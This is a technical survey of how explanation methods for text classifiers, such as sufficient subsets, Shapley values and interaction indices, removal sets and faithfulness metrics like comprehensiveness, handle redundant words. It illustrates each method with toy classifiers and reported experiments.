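The subsets describe the network more than the text. Carter and colleagues trained a second network of a different type, with similar accuracy, and found that subsets sufficient for one network were usually insufficient for the other. The sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma were not always sufficient either. In one review, the network predicted 0.93 from the full text but only 0.62 from the marked sentences.

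### Subsets that share a word

SIS removes each subset before it looks for the next, so it can't find two subsets that share a word, a limit that Camburu and colleagues point out. In "Tastes good, refreshing", the taste classifier returns 0.6 for "Tastes" with either of the other words. If SIS returns {Tastes, good} first, it removes "Tastes", and "refreshing" never appears in the explanation. For the synonym classifier with a threshold of 0.85, all three sufficient subsets contain "funny", so SIS finds only one of them.

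Carter and colleagues chose separate subsets to keep the search fast and the explanations short. According to Camburu and colleagues, many other methods, including L2X and INVASE, return a single subset. With a single subset, readers can't tell whether a missing word was irrelevant or had a substitute.

A complete list of overlapping subsets can be too long to read. Suppose a classifier requires praise for each of five aspects of a beer, and a review has three interchangeable words of praise for each. There are 3⁵ = 243 minimal sufficient subsets, but only five minimal removal sets, one for each aspect. If any one of five three-word phrases is enough, there are five sufficient subsets and 243 removal sets. The better kind of set to list depends on how the words overlap, which nobody knows in advance.

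Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025) define the smallest sufficient sets in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis* and also report their union, which contains every feature that appears in at least one of them. The union includes "refreshing", but it doesn't show how the words combine. It contains the same two words whether either one is enough alone or both are necessary.

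### Removal sets for text

According to *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019), Martens and Provost explained a document's classification with a minimal set of words whose removal would change the document's class. They gave an algorithm for finding this set and tried it on two collections of documents.

Carter and colleagues object that searching for words whose removal flips a decision can turn up artefacts that are hard to interpret. They also prefer sufficient subsets because these justify the decision without any other words, while the effect of removing words depends on the text that remains.

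*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces a related method called FRED. It makes about 3,000 copies of a text, changing each word in each copy with probability ½. A changed word becomes either a mask symbol or a random word with the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment. FRED then looks for the smallest set of words whose joint absence lowers the average output by a chosen share, 15% by default.

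Because FRED averages over damaged copies, its set can differ from a true removal set. For the review with three synonyms and "funny", the average output over all copies is 0.65, so the drop must be at least 0.0975. The average output is 0.125 lower in copies without "funny" and 0.075 lower in copies without a given synonym. FRED therefore returns {funny}, although the output is still 0.6 when only "funny" is removed from the full review. If the user requires a 50% drop, FRED needs three words, and it returns the three synonyms because they produce the largest drop.

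Lopardo and colleagues prove that when a classifier outputs 1 only if several particular words are all present, FRED returns only the word that occurs least often in the text, because removing every copy of it is enough to change the output. This is correct for a removal set, but readers won't learn from it that the other words were just as necessary.

The experiments favour FRED only slightly. On restaurant reviews, removing FRED's words lowered the RoBERTa network's confidence by 0.548 on average, compared with 0.528 for LIME and 0.323 for SHAP. On IMDb film reviews, the average drops were 0.249 for FRED and 0.219 for LIME, but FRED removed 6.9% of the words and LIME 3.8%. For one classifier of hateful tweets, LIME and SHAP did better than the version of FRED that uses mask symbols, and about as well as the other version.

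### Two scores for each word

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, still score single words, but they give each word two scores. Necessity is the probability that replacing the word changes the prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that the word's presence produces the prediction when other words differ. For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" in the sentence "I hate women" should have high necessity, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, and low sufficiency, since most texts that mention women aren't hateful.

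These scores distinguish two-word cases that have the same Shapley values. If either word is enough, each has high sufficiency and low necessity. If both are needed, each has low sufficiency and high necessity.

To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues replace random groups of words with text from a language model, about 100 times per word. They trained the language model only on harmless texts. A model trained on all kinds of text might often fill the gaps around "Muslims" with hateful words. The classifier would then react to those words, and "Muslims" would wrongly appear sufficient. Similarly, a method that fills gaps with likely words gives "Los" credit for "Angeles".

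They trained six BERT-based classifiers, using three datasets and labels for either hate speech or abusive language in general. They calculated the scores on hateful sentences about women or Muslims from the HateCheck test set. Two of the abuse classifiers had almost the same average SHAP score for "Muslims" but behaved very differently.

| | Trained on the Founta data | Trained on the Davidson data |
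|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Necessity | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Neutral or positive sentences about Muslims flagged as abuse | 78% | 22% |

The first classifier often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims, as its high sufficiency suggests. It also had the lowest necessity scores of the six classifiers for both groups, and it flagged 37% of insults aimed at objects, such as cauliflower, compared with 14% for the next-highest classifier. So for many hateful sentences about Muslims, either the group's name or the hostile wording may have been enough on its own to trigger a flag, which is likely a case of redundancy in a real network.

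The evidence covers only six classifiers and two groups, and the generated replacements varied in quality. Balkır and colleagues expected lower necessity in classifiers trained on abuse labels, because abuse doesn't have to target a protected group. They found this in every comparison except the Davidson classifiers' scores for "women", where necessity rose from 0.58 to 0.82.

### Two defensible answers

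So far, each method has answered its own question correctly on the toy classifiers, and the answers still disagree. Camburu and colleagues argue that for some predictions there is no single correct answer in terms of words. For the first sentence, their argument runs as follows:

1. The rule classifier returns 0.7 because the text contains "nice". "Good" would be the important word for a different prediction, 0.6. So "nice" is the only important word here.
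2. If someone deletes "nice", the classifier uses "good" to return 0.6 instead of 0. So "good" is important too.
3. Both claims follow from the published rules, so neither rests on a mistake about the classifier.
4. The prediction therefore has at least two correct explanations. Minimal sufficient subsets give the first, and Shapley values give the second.
5. A comparison that accepts only one of them as correct is unfair to methods that aim for the other.

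The first answer gives the words that are enough to produce this prediction, and the second gives the words that matter across nearby inputs, including versions of the sentence with words removed. The two answers conflict more sharply for the second sentence, where the sufficient subset {very, good} leaves out "nice" but the Shapley values rank "nice" above "very". In simpler texts such as "The movie was good", both answers are the same word, which Camburu and colleagues think is why researchers have overlooked the difference.

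Sundararajan, Taly and Yan considered a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to *x*₁, while the Shapley values are 0.5 for each input. They called the preference between these two results subjective.

Lundberg and Lee used the maximum of three inputs, 5, 4 and 0, which they presented to people as a story about three players who earn money according to the highest score among them. All the participants divided the 5 into 3, 2 and 0, the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee don't say how many people took part or what instructions they received. The story may also have influenced the result, since it is about sharing money fairly. If the question had been whose score determined the payment, the participants might have named only the player who scored 5.

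#### Where each answer falls short

Camburu and colleagues don't think either answer is always better. Sufficient subsets show redundancy more clearly. Readers can tell from the subset {nice} that "good" isn't necessary for the 0.7, which they can't tell from the Shapley values.

In the beer review with a good smell and a bad taste, neither answer works well. The subset {amazing, appearance} omits the smell and the taste, even though the classifier counts both and they cancel out. The Shapley values include them but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, five times as much for one as for the other, although the classifier treats all aspects equally.

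Removal artefacts affect both Shapley values and sufficient subsets. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", changing "horrible" to "amazing" lowers the Shapley value of "Tastes" from 0.26 to 0.02, although the score for the smell stays the same. The sufficient subset is {peculiar, smell} in both versions. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the sufficient subsets are misleading because "Tastes" forms one with either "amazing", although the second describes the smell. The first "amazing" has a clearly higher Shapley value than the second.

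The stricter definition of sufficiency removes this second artefact. Putting "smell" back makes {Tastes, second "amazing"} insufficient, because "amazing" then describes the smell. {Tastes, first "amazing"} remains sufficient whichever other words are put back. But for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the stricter definition adds "Tastes" to the set, because without "Tastes", "horrible" could describe the smell. Camburu and colleagues would call this an artefact too. One could reply that "Tastes" does affect how the classifier reads the original sentence, since it stops "horrible" from describing the smell.

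### Three programs with the same values

Camburu and colleagues' first premise is that the classifier returned 0.7 because of "nice". They know this from the order of the rules, which an explainer that only removes words has no access to. As noted earlier, a program that returns the highest matching score has the same *v* as the rule classifier.

A third program, which keeps a running total, does the same. "Good" adds 0.6, "very" before it adds another 0.3, and "nice" then raises any total below 0.7 to 0.7. In the first sentence, "good" adds 0.6 and "nice" adds only 0.1. Yet for all three programs, the minimal sufficient subset for an output of 0.7 is {nice}, and the Shapley values are the same. So if "the important word" means the word that the program used, {nice} is right for the rule classifier and wrong for the third program. Choosing different words to remove can't solve this, because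 the three programs give the same output as each other on every one of the 256 subsets.

The first premise is therefore too strong if it describes the program's steps. The weaker claim that "nice" alone gives 0.7 and "good" alone doesn't is true of all three programs. The second premise needs no change, because *v* determines what happens after someone deletes "nice".

The weaker form also changes the conclusion. The two explanations don't conflict, because they give different information about the same four outputs. One gives the words that are enough for 0.7, and the other gives how much each word adds on average. Both results are definite and anyone can check them, but the choice of which to look for remains subjective. Camburu and colleagues' warning about unfair comparisons still applies, since a method that finds one correctly can fail a test designed for the other.

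### Stating the question, choosing one, or answering both

Camburu and colleagues want researchers to specify exactly what kind of explanation their method aims for. Such a specification takes little effort, and it would have to include the details that change the answer. For SIS, these include the way of hiding words and the threshold. For example, {good} appears as a subset with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7.

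Camburu and colleagues would leave the choice between explanations to users, whose needs differ. A moderator who worries that a classifier flags every mention of Muslims needs to know whether that word alone is sufficient for a flag. Someone who wants to rewrite a harmless post that was flagged needs a removal set. The researchers left it to future studies to find out how much each type of explanation helps people.

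They also suggest reporting both explanations. For the first sentence, the two together recover the whole table of outputs. The subset {nice} shows that *v*(nice) is 0.7, the same as the full output, so "good" adds nothing after "nice". The Shapley value of "good", 0.3, must then be half of what it adds alone, so *v*(good) is 0.6.

The two explanations together are less informative when more words interact. Camburu and colleagues say that they reveal that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancel out in the beer review. They do show that these words pull in opposite directions and make no difference overall, but readers can't tell exact cancellation from a surplus hidden by the cap. If "good" were worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, the total would be 1.2, which the cap would reduce to 1, and the subset {amazing, appearance} would still be sufficient. For the second sentence, the subset {very, good} leaves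 five of the eight outputs unknown, and the Shapley values provide only two more independent equations.

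## Scores for pairs of words

For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the rule classifier's Shapley values are 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice". They would be the same for a classifier that returns 0.7 when both words are present, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. A score for the two words as a pair can distinguish these classifiers.

### The Shapley interaction index

An interaction index compares what two words add together with what they add separately. For a set *S* that contains neither *i* nor *j*, the joint effect is

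Δᵢⱼ(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*)

This is how much the added value of *i* changes when *j* is already there. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens described in 1999, averages the joint effect over all such sets:

*I*ᵢⱼ = the sum, over all sets *S* that lack *i* and *j*, of [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(*S*)

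The weights come from treating the two words as one item and putting the resulting *n* − 1 items in a random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in *S* come before the pair.

If only two words matter, the index is just the joint effect on the empty set.

| | *v*(*a*) | *v*(*b*) | *v*(*a*, *b*) | Shapley value of each | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
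| Independent evidence | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

The interaction index of "good" and "nice" in the rule classifier's first sentence is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.6. For the other classifier, which needs both words, it is 0.7 − 0 − 0.1 + 0 = +0.6. Any *v* and its mirror image have interaction indices of equal size and opposite sign.

In "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", each pair of relevant words has two joint effects, one when the third relevant word is absent and one when it is present. Each effect has a weight of ½.

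| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, good | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.65 |
| very, good | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| very, nice | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The phrase "very good" has the positive score, and "good" and "nice", which can replace each other as praise, have the large negative one. "Very" and "nice" overlap slightly because "very" adds less to "good" when "nice" has already raised the output to 0.7.

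A negative index can have causes other than redundancy, although *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), like many other papers, interprets negative indices as redundancy and positive ones as synergy. In "Good cast, nice music, overall dull", the index of "good" and "overall" is −0.3 because "overall" makes the classifier ignore the praise, even though it doesn't replace it. In the saturating classifier, two positive words that contribute independent evidence have an index of about −0.64 in probability and exactly 0 in log-odds.

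The index also moves closer to zero as a group of synonyms grows. Two synonyms have a joint effect of −0.6 only if no other synonym is present, so with *k* synonyms each pair gets −0.6/(*k* − 1), which is −0.3 for three synonyms and −0.07 for ten. Someone who looks only for strongly negative pairs could therefore miss the most redundant words in a review.

Some evidence suggests that the index works on trained classifiers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes an experiment with invented tokens inserted into Portuguese training texts, including two interchangeable tokens that each determined the same label. The task was to classify the evidence as unique, redundant, synergic or none of these. On the redundant type, the Shapley interaction index reached a macro F1 score of 0.901, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.300 for a Bayesian method. The experiment couldn't test the other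 types properly. For example, two tokens that were supposed to work only together each had a sizeable effect alone.

Pair scores can also guide a search for sets of words to remove. *CIDR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for sentiment classifiers, using pair scores based on integrated gradients.

### Which word makes the other redundant

The index is symmetric, so *I*ᵢⱼ equals *I*ⱼᵢ. If "good" were worth 0.7 and "nice" 0.6, "nice" would be the redundant word, but the index would still be −0.6.

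When only two words matter, their Shapley values and the index together show which word is redundant given the other. A word's Shapley value plus half the index equals what the word adds when the other is already present. This is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for "good" and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for "nice". With more words, the Shapley value and the index average over different sets, so this calculation is no longer exact.

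Masoomi and colleagues build the direction into the score. Their bivariate Shapley score of *i* given *j* uses the ordinary Shapley formula but keeps only the sets that contain *j*:

*E*(*i* given *j*) = the sum, over all sets *S* that contain *j* and lack *i*, of [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

A word's score given another word *j* is the part of its Shapley value that comes from orders in which *j* is added before it. In the first example sentence, "good" adds nothing after "nice", so its score given "nice" is 0. "Nice" adds 0.1 when it comes after "good", which happens in half of all orders, so its score given "good" is 0.05. The remaining 0.35 of the Shapley value of "nice" comes from orders in which it is added before "good".

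| Word scored | Given "good" | Given "nice" | Given "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | | 0 | 0.1 |
| nice | 0.05 | | 0.15 |
| movie | 0 | 0 | |

A zero in one direction counts as directional redundancy, and zeros in both as mutual redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues then draw a redundancy graph, with an arrow from each word to every word it makes redundant. In the first sentence, an arrow runs from "nice" to "good", and arrows run from both to the six irrelevant words. Those six also have arrows to one another, so they count as interchangeable.

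The synonym classifier's graph has arrows in both directions between every two synonyms, however many there are. The zero scores these arrows represent stay at zero in larger groups of synonyms, whereas the interaction index shrinks.

In the second sentence, "nice" is redundant only when "very" and "good" are both present. Its score is therefore still 0.017 given "good" alone and 0.117 given "very" alone, and the graph has no arrow to it from either word. Masoomi and colleagues extend the definition to several conditioning words, and the score of "nice" given both words is 0, but the number of scores grows with each extra conditioning word.

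In the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the most influential words by ordinary Shapley value are "awful", "worst" and "surprisingly". The value for "surprisingly" is negative, meaning that the word pushes the network towards a favourable verdict, although the network's verdict was unfavourable. The bivariate scores show that "worst" has already cancelled this effect. Without them, a reader might conclude that deleting "surprisingly" would make the verdict harsher.

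### Bivariate Shapley on film reviews

Masoomi and colleagues ran their method on a recurrent neural network that classifies IMDB film reviews of up to 400 tokens. They removed a word by setting its embedding to zero. Estimating all the pair scores for one review took 207 seconds with random sampling and 1.9 seconds with a version of KernelSHAP. Computing the Shapley interaction index took 160 seconds.

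The KernelSHAP version is fast because it can use the same classifier runs for every conditioning word. To get the scores given "nice", it sets the existing outputs to zero for every copy without "nice" and repeats only the final fitting step.

To test directional redundancy, they masked the words at the receiving end of the redundancy graph, and then masked the others instead.

| Version | Words masked | Share of words masked | Accuracy afterwards |
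|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | redundant | 3.5% | 100% |
| Sampling | others | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| KernelSHAP | redundant | 23.7% | 97.2% |
| KernelSHAP | others | 76.3% | 54.0% |

Accuracy here presumably means agreement with the network's original predictions, because the network itself classifies only 88.1% of reviews correctly.

The 100% figure comes from removing a few words and the 54% figure from removing almost the entire review, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. Any network with two possible answers will do little better than chance on 3.5% of a text. A fair comparison would mask equal numbers of redundant and other words. The KernelSHAP results are somewhat more informative, since nearly a quarter of the words could be removed with little loss, but they also lack a comparison with removing a random quarter.

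In the toy sentence's graph, the words that receive edges are the six irrelevant ones, because "good" makes them redundant. Masking them leaves "good" in place, so this doesn't test whether "good" is redundant given "nice". If the same happens in real reviews, the test mostly confirms that words like "movie" don't matter.

Their test of mutual redundancy is more relevant. They masked random words within groups whose words were interchangeable according to the graph, leaving as few as one word per group, and this had little effect on accuracy. Groups found with symmetric pair scores were less interchangeable.

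They also used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to turn the pair scores into a single ranking of words. Accuracy was still 100% after they masked the lowest-ranked half of each IMDB review, but ordinary Shapley values gave the same result, so this test shows no benefit from the pair scores. With a ranking based on the interaction index, accuracy was only 64.4%.

### Zeros from cancellation

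A bivariate score can also be zero because positive and negative added values cancel. This could happen in "Her acting never fails to impress", an example sentence from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Suppose "never" lowers a classifier's output by 0.4, or raises it by 0.2 if "fails" is also present. Three of the six orders of "never", "fails" and "impress" have "impress" before "never". In one of these three, "never" comes before "fails" and adds −0.4. In the other two, it comes after "fails" and adds 0.2, so the three values sum to zero.

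| Order | "never" adds |
|---|---|
| impress, never, fails | −0.4 |
| impress, fails, never | 0.2 |
| fails, impress, never | 0.2 |

The sum is zero, so "never" counts as redundant given "impress", although it changes the output in every case.

Masoomi and colleagues assume that adding a word never lowers *v*, which would exclude such cases. The assumption fails in their own experiments, where some scores, such as that of "surprisingly", are negative. One remedy is to average the sizes of the added values, ignoring their signs. This average is zero only if every added value is zero.

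### Groups of three or more words

The joint effect of three words is how much the third word changes the joint effect of the other two. In the second sentence it is −0.1, the difference between the two middle columns of the table for each pair. The Shapley values, the pair scores and this number are together enough to recover all eight outputs.

The sign is harder to interpret for larger groups. A negative score indicates redundancy for pairs, but this rule fails for groups of three. If any one of three synonyms is enough for an output of 0.6, their joint effect is 0.6 − (3 · 0.6) + (3 · 0.6) = 0.6. The joint effect is also 0.6 if all three words are necessary, so the score can't distinguish the two cases, as with single words. For four words the signs differ again, with −0.6 for synonyms and +0.6 for words that are all necessary.

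Pair scores can also include effects that need a third word. If three words are all necessary for an output of 0.6, the Shapley interaction index gives 0.3 to each pair, although no pair has any effect without the third word. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* with a function of three inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, whereas the related Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair zero. They argue that one signed number per pair inevitably mixes different mechanisms, and propose giving each feature separate values for its unique, redundant and synergistic information.

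A classifier's outputs can be written as a sum of terms that each apply only when every word in a group is present. Three synonyms then require seven terms, each 0.6 or −0.6. If each term instead applies when at least one word in its group is present, a single term of 0.6 covers all three synonyms. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for such "OR" interactions.

### Finding groups in long texts

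A review of 256 words has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 features, because they considered every group up to a given size. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few small groups matter.

SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum with one coefficient for each group of words. It adds the coefficient if an even number of the group's words are masked and subtracts it if the number is odd. If nearly all coefficients are close to zero, SPEX doesn't need to check each group separately. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique normally used to repair messages garbled in transmission. Each important group then produces a recognisable pattern in the outputs, and a decoding algorithm uses that pattern to identify the group's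 words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT with film reviews, and on a small Llama model with two question-answering datasets. They used each explanation to predict the model's outputs on 10,000 randomly masked copies of a text, and measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score single features.

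Negative interaction scores may indicate redundancy. In an image with the description "A dog playing with a basketball", different parts of the dog had negative scores together, which suggests that some parts could make up for others. The dog and the ball had a positive score together.

In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations didn't show how the sentences combined, so they couldn't confirm that part of SPEX's explanation. It also points out that researchers had tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

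SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. Butler and colleagues reduced this roughly tenfold with ProxySPEX. They had noticed that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In 20 examples from film reviews and 20 from image captioning, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller than an important group were also important.

ProxySPEX works as follows:

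1. Mask random sets of words and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict those outputs. Such trees are good at learning nested groups.
3. Calculate the interactions from the trees, which requires no more runs of the original model.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in their tests.

On four datasets, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear formula with one weight per feature. For a 256-word review, this took 4,096 to 16,384 runs. Butler and colleagues found that the trees do worse when large groups matter but the smaller groups inside them don't. Synonyms don't fit this pattern, because every smaller group of synonyms has a coefficient of the same size.

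#### What a good fit can miss

Random masks keep about half the words, so they rarely remove every member of a large redundant group. With ten synonyms, only one mask in 1,024 removes all ten on average. For the synonym classifier with *k* = 10, a formula with only a constant and a weight for "funny" reaches an *R*² of 0.98, even though the synonyms contribute 0.6 of the 0.85. With three synonyms, the same kind of formula reaches only 0.28.

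*R*² can also be low for correct scores that weren't designed to predict the classifier's output on masked texts. Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP's *R*² was below zero in the earlier experiments. For the synonym classifier with three synonyms, adding up the exact Shapley values of the words kept gives an *R*² of −0.36. Most of the error comes from omitting a constant, and adding a suitable one raises *R*² to 0.56.

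#### A 2026 successor

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs. It calculates the trees' interaction indices much faster than ProxySPEX and can use the same model runs to correct for differences between the trees and the original model. On 54 datasets, including language, image and tabular data, its estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions.

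The correction works best for single features. For groups of *k* features, the bound on its random error grows in proportion to *n*^(*k*−1), so correcting scores for larger groups can make them worse. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, unless the number of runs is very large. Users would therefore usually have to rely on the trees alone for a 256-word review.

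More accurate estimates don't make the scores easier to understand. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both warn that people find interactions slow to read, and call for better ways to display them.

### Words, pairs and passages compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages. They used three techniques for each type, including bivariate Shapley for token pairs. To form passages, they grouped tokens with strong pair scores and averaged the scores.

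The classifiers, built on BERT and BART, handled two tasks: comparing pairs of sentences (SNLI) and checking claims against evidence (FEVER). Explanations made of pairs or passages contain more tokens than those made of single tokens, so Sun and colleagues compared explanations with equal numbers of distinct tokens.

| Test | Best type of explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the top tokens changes the prediction | single tokens |
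| Keeping only the top tokens preserves the prediction | passage pairs |
| The tokens match those that people marked | passage pairs and token pairs |
| A second model learns to predict the classifier's outputs with the explanation's help | passage pairs |
| The scores concentrate on a few items | single tokens and passage pairs |

Passage pairs did best overall, but this doesn't show that they reveal redundancy well. Each pair had to join part of one text with part of the other, such as a word in a claim and a word in the evidence, so two synonyms in the same piece of evidence could never form a pair. The removal tests also reduced each explanation to a set of tokens, and therefore couldn't measure whether a pair's score correctly showed that either word was enough or that both were necessary.

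## Tests that remove the top-ranked words

Sun and colleagues judged explanations by removing the top-ranked tokens from a text, or by keeping only those tokens. Most automatic tests of faithfulness do one or the other. When words are redundant, different explanations do best on the two tests, even if every importance score is correct by its own definition.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

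DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the tests their usual names. Let *R* be the set of words that an explanation ranks highest, and *N* the set of all words in the text:

- comprehensiveness = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ *R*), the drop in output when the top words go;
- sufficiency = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*R*), the drop when only the top words stay.

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low number means that the words are sufficient.)

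The synonym classifier returns 0.85 for the three-word review "Superb, excellent, funny". Leave-one-out ranks "funny" first, with a score of 0.25, and gives both synonyms 0. Shapley values rank the synonyms first, with 0.3 each, and give "funny" 0.25.

| Top-ranked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| funny (leave-one-out, top 1) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| superb (Shapley, top 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
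| funny, superb (leave-one-out, top 2) | 0.25 | 0 |
| superb, excellent (Shapley, top 2) | 0.6 | 0.25 |

When *R* contains one word, leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness and Shapley does better on sufficiency. Both results reverse when *R* contains two words, although the classifier, the review and the scores stay the same.

A list of top-ranked words scores better on comprehensiveness if it includes every synonym that provides the same evidence, because one remaining synonym is enough to keep the 0.6. It scores better on sufficiency if it includes only one of them, because a second synonym takes a place that could go to "funny". Removal sets and sufficient subsets differ in the same way.

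DeYoung and colleagues applied both tests to seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. To turn scores into a set of words, they selected the top-scoring words for each dataset, taking as many as people had marked on average. They noticed that people often mark enough evidence for an answer without marking all of it, so they paid for a second, exhaustive round of marking for some datasets. They didn't claim that their measures were the best, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

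### Averaging over many cut-offs

Because the result depends so much on how many words are removed, researchers usually average over several counts. They remove the top word, then the top two, and so on, and plot the output after each step. The average drop in the output is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, while other researchers use every possible count.

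For the three-word review, comprehensiveness averages the drops after removing the top one, two and three words, and sufficiency averages the drops when only the top two words, only the top word, and no words are kept.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb, excellent, funny (Shapley) | 0.483 | 0.450 |
| funny, superb, excellent (leave-one-out) | 0.450 | 0.483 |
| superb, funny, excellent | 0.367 | 0.367 |

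The last ranking has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, so averaging doesn't remove the conflict. It also makes the scores depend on the number of synonyms. For the review "Superb, excellent, wonderful, funny", comprehensiveness is 0.363 for a ranking with the synonyms first and 0.4 for one with "funny" first. The synonyms-first ranking now scores lower because removing synonyms has no effect until the third step, and the first two steps lower the average.

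DeYoung and colleagues report that for film reviews, which average 774 tokens, LIME's top words had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. So the classifier's prediction changed little whether LIME's words were removed or were the only words kept. Redundant praise would produce this pattern, but so would a probability that levels off near 1. In e-SNLI, where sentence pairs average 16 tokens and leave less room for repetition, both numbers were much higher, at 0.437 and 0.389.

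A random ranking serves as a baseline. On the film reviews, it had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, so LIME clearly beat it. But redundancy also changes the random ranking's scores, and it makes any ranking look more sufficient. Keeping each word of a review with probability ½ lowers the synonym classifier's output by 0.275 on average when the review has two synonyms, but by only 0.144 when it has five.

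Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. Many scores improved, although they had expected explanations to get worse. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT (normalised to run from 0 to 1) was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.23 on IMDB film reviews. The score of a random ranking also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19. In some comparisons, random rankings matched or beat real methods, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking.

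### Different limits for different classifiers

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 could be excellent or poor, depending on the highest score that any ranking could reach. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this limit depends on how a classifier combines its evidence. They compare two functions of four inputs, all equal to 1:

- 0.7 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is present, plus 0.3 if *x*₃ or *x*₄ is present;
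- 0.7 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both present, plus 0.3 if *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both present.

Every ranking of the inputs has an AOPC between 0.325 and 0.6 for the "or" function, and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the "and" function. The best explanation for "or", whose inputs are redundant, therefore gets a lower comprehensiveness score than the worst explanation for "and", whose inputs must all be present. Sufficiency scores favor "or" instead. Comparing either score between the two functions would measure redundancy rather than the quality of the explanations.

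The correction is to rescale each score by the limits for that classifier and that text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Calculating the limits exactly requires trying every ranking, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with beam search, which builds rankings word by word and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five rankings at each step, the search took about a minute for a 100-word text on a BERT classifier and about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

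Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it seldom changed the order of explanation methods within one model. Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that compared models without normalising.

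Normalising can't change the order of the methods for a single text, because every method's score goes through the same formula. In the three-word review, the limits are 0.367 and 0.483. The Shapley ranking gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, the leave-one-out ranking gets 0.71, and the ranking "superb, funny, excellent" gets 0. Their sufficiency scores, where lower is better, are 0.71, 1 and 0. Normalising makes classifiers comparable, but it doesn't settle whether to list every copy or only one.

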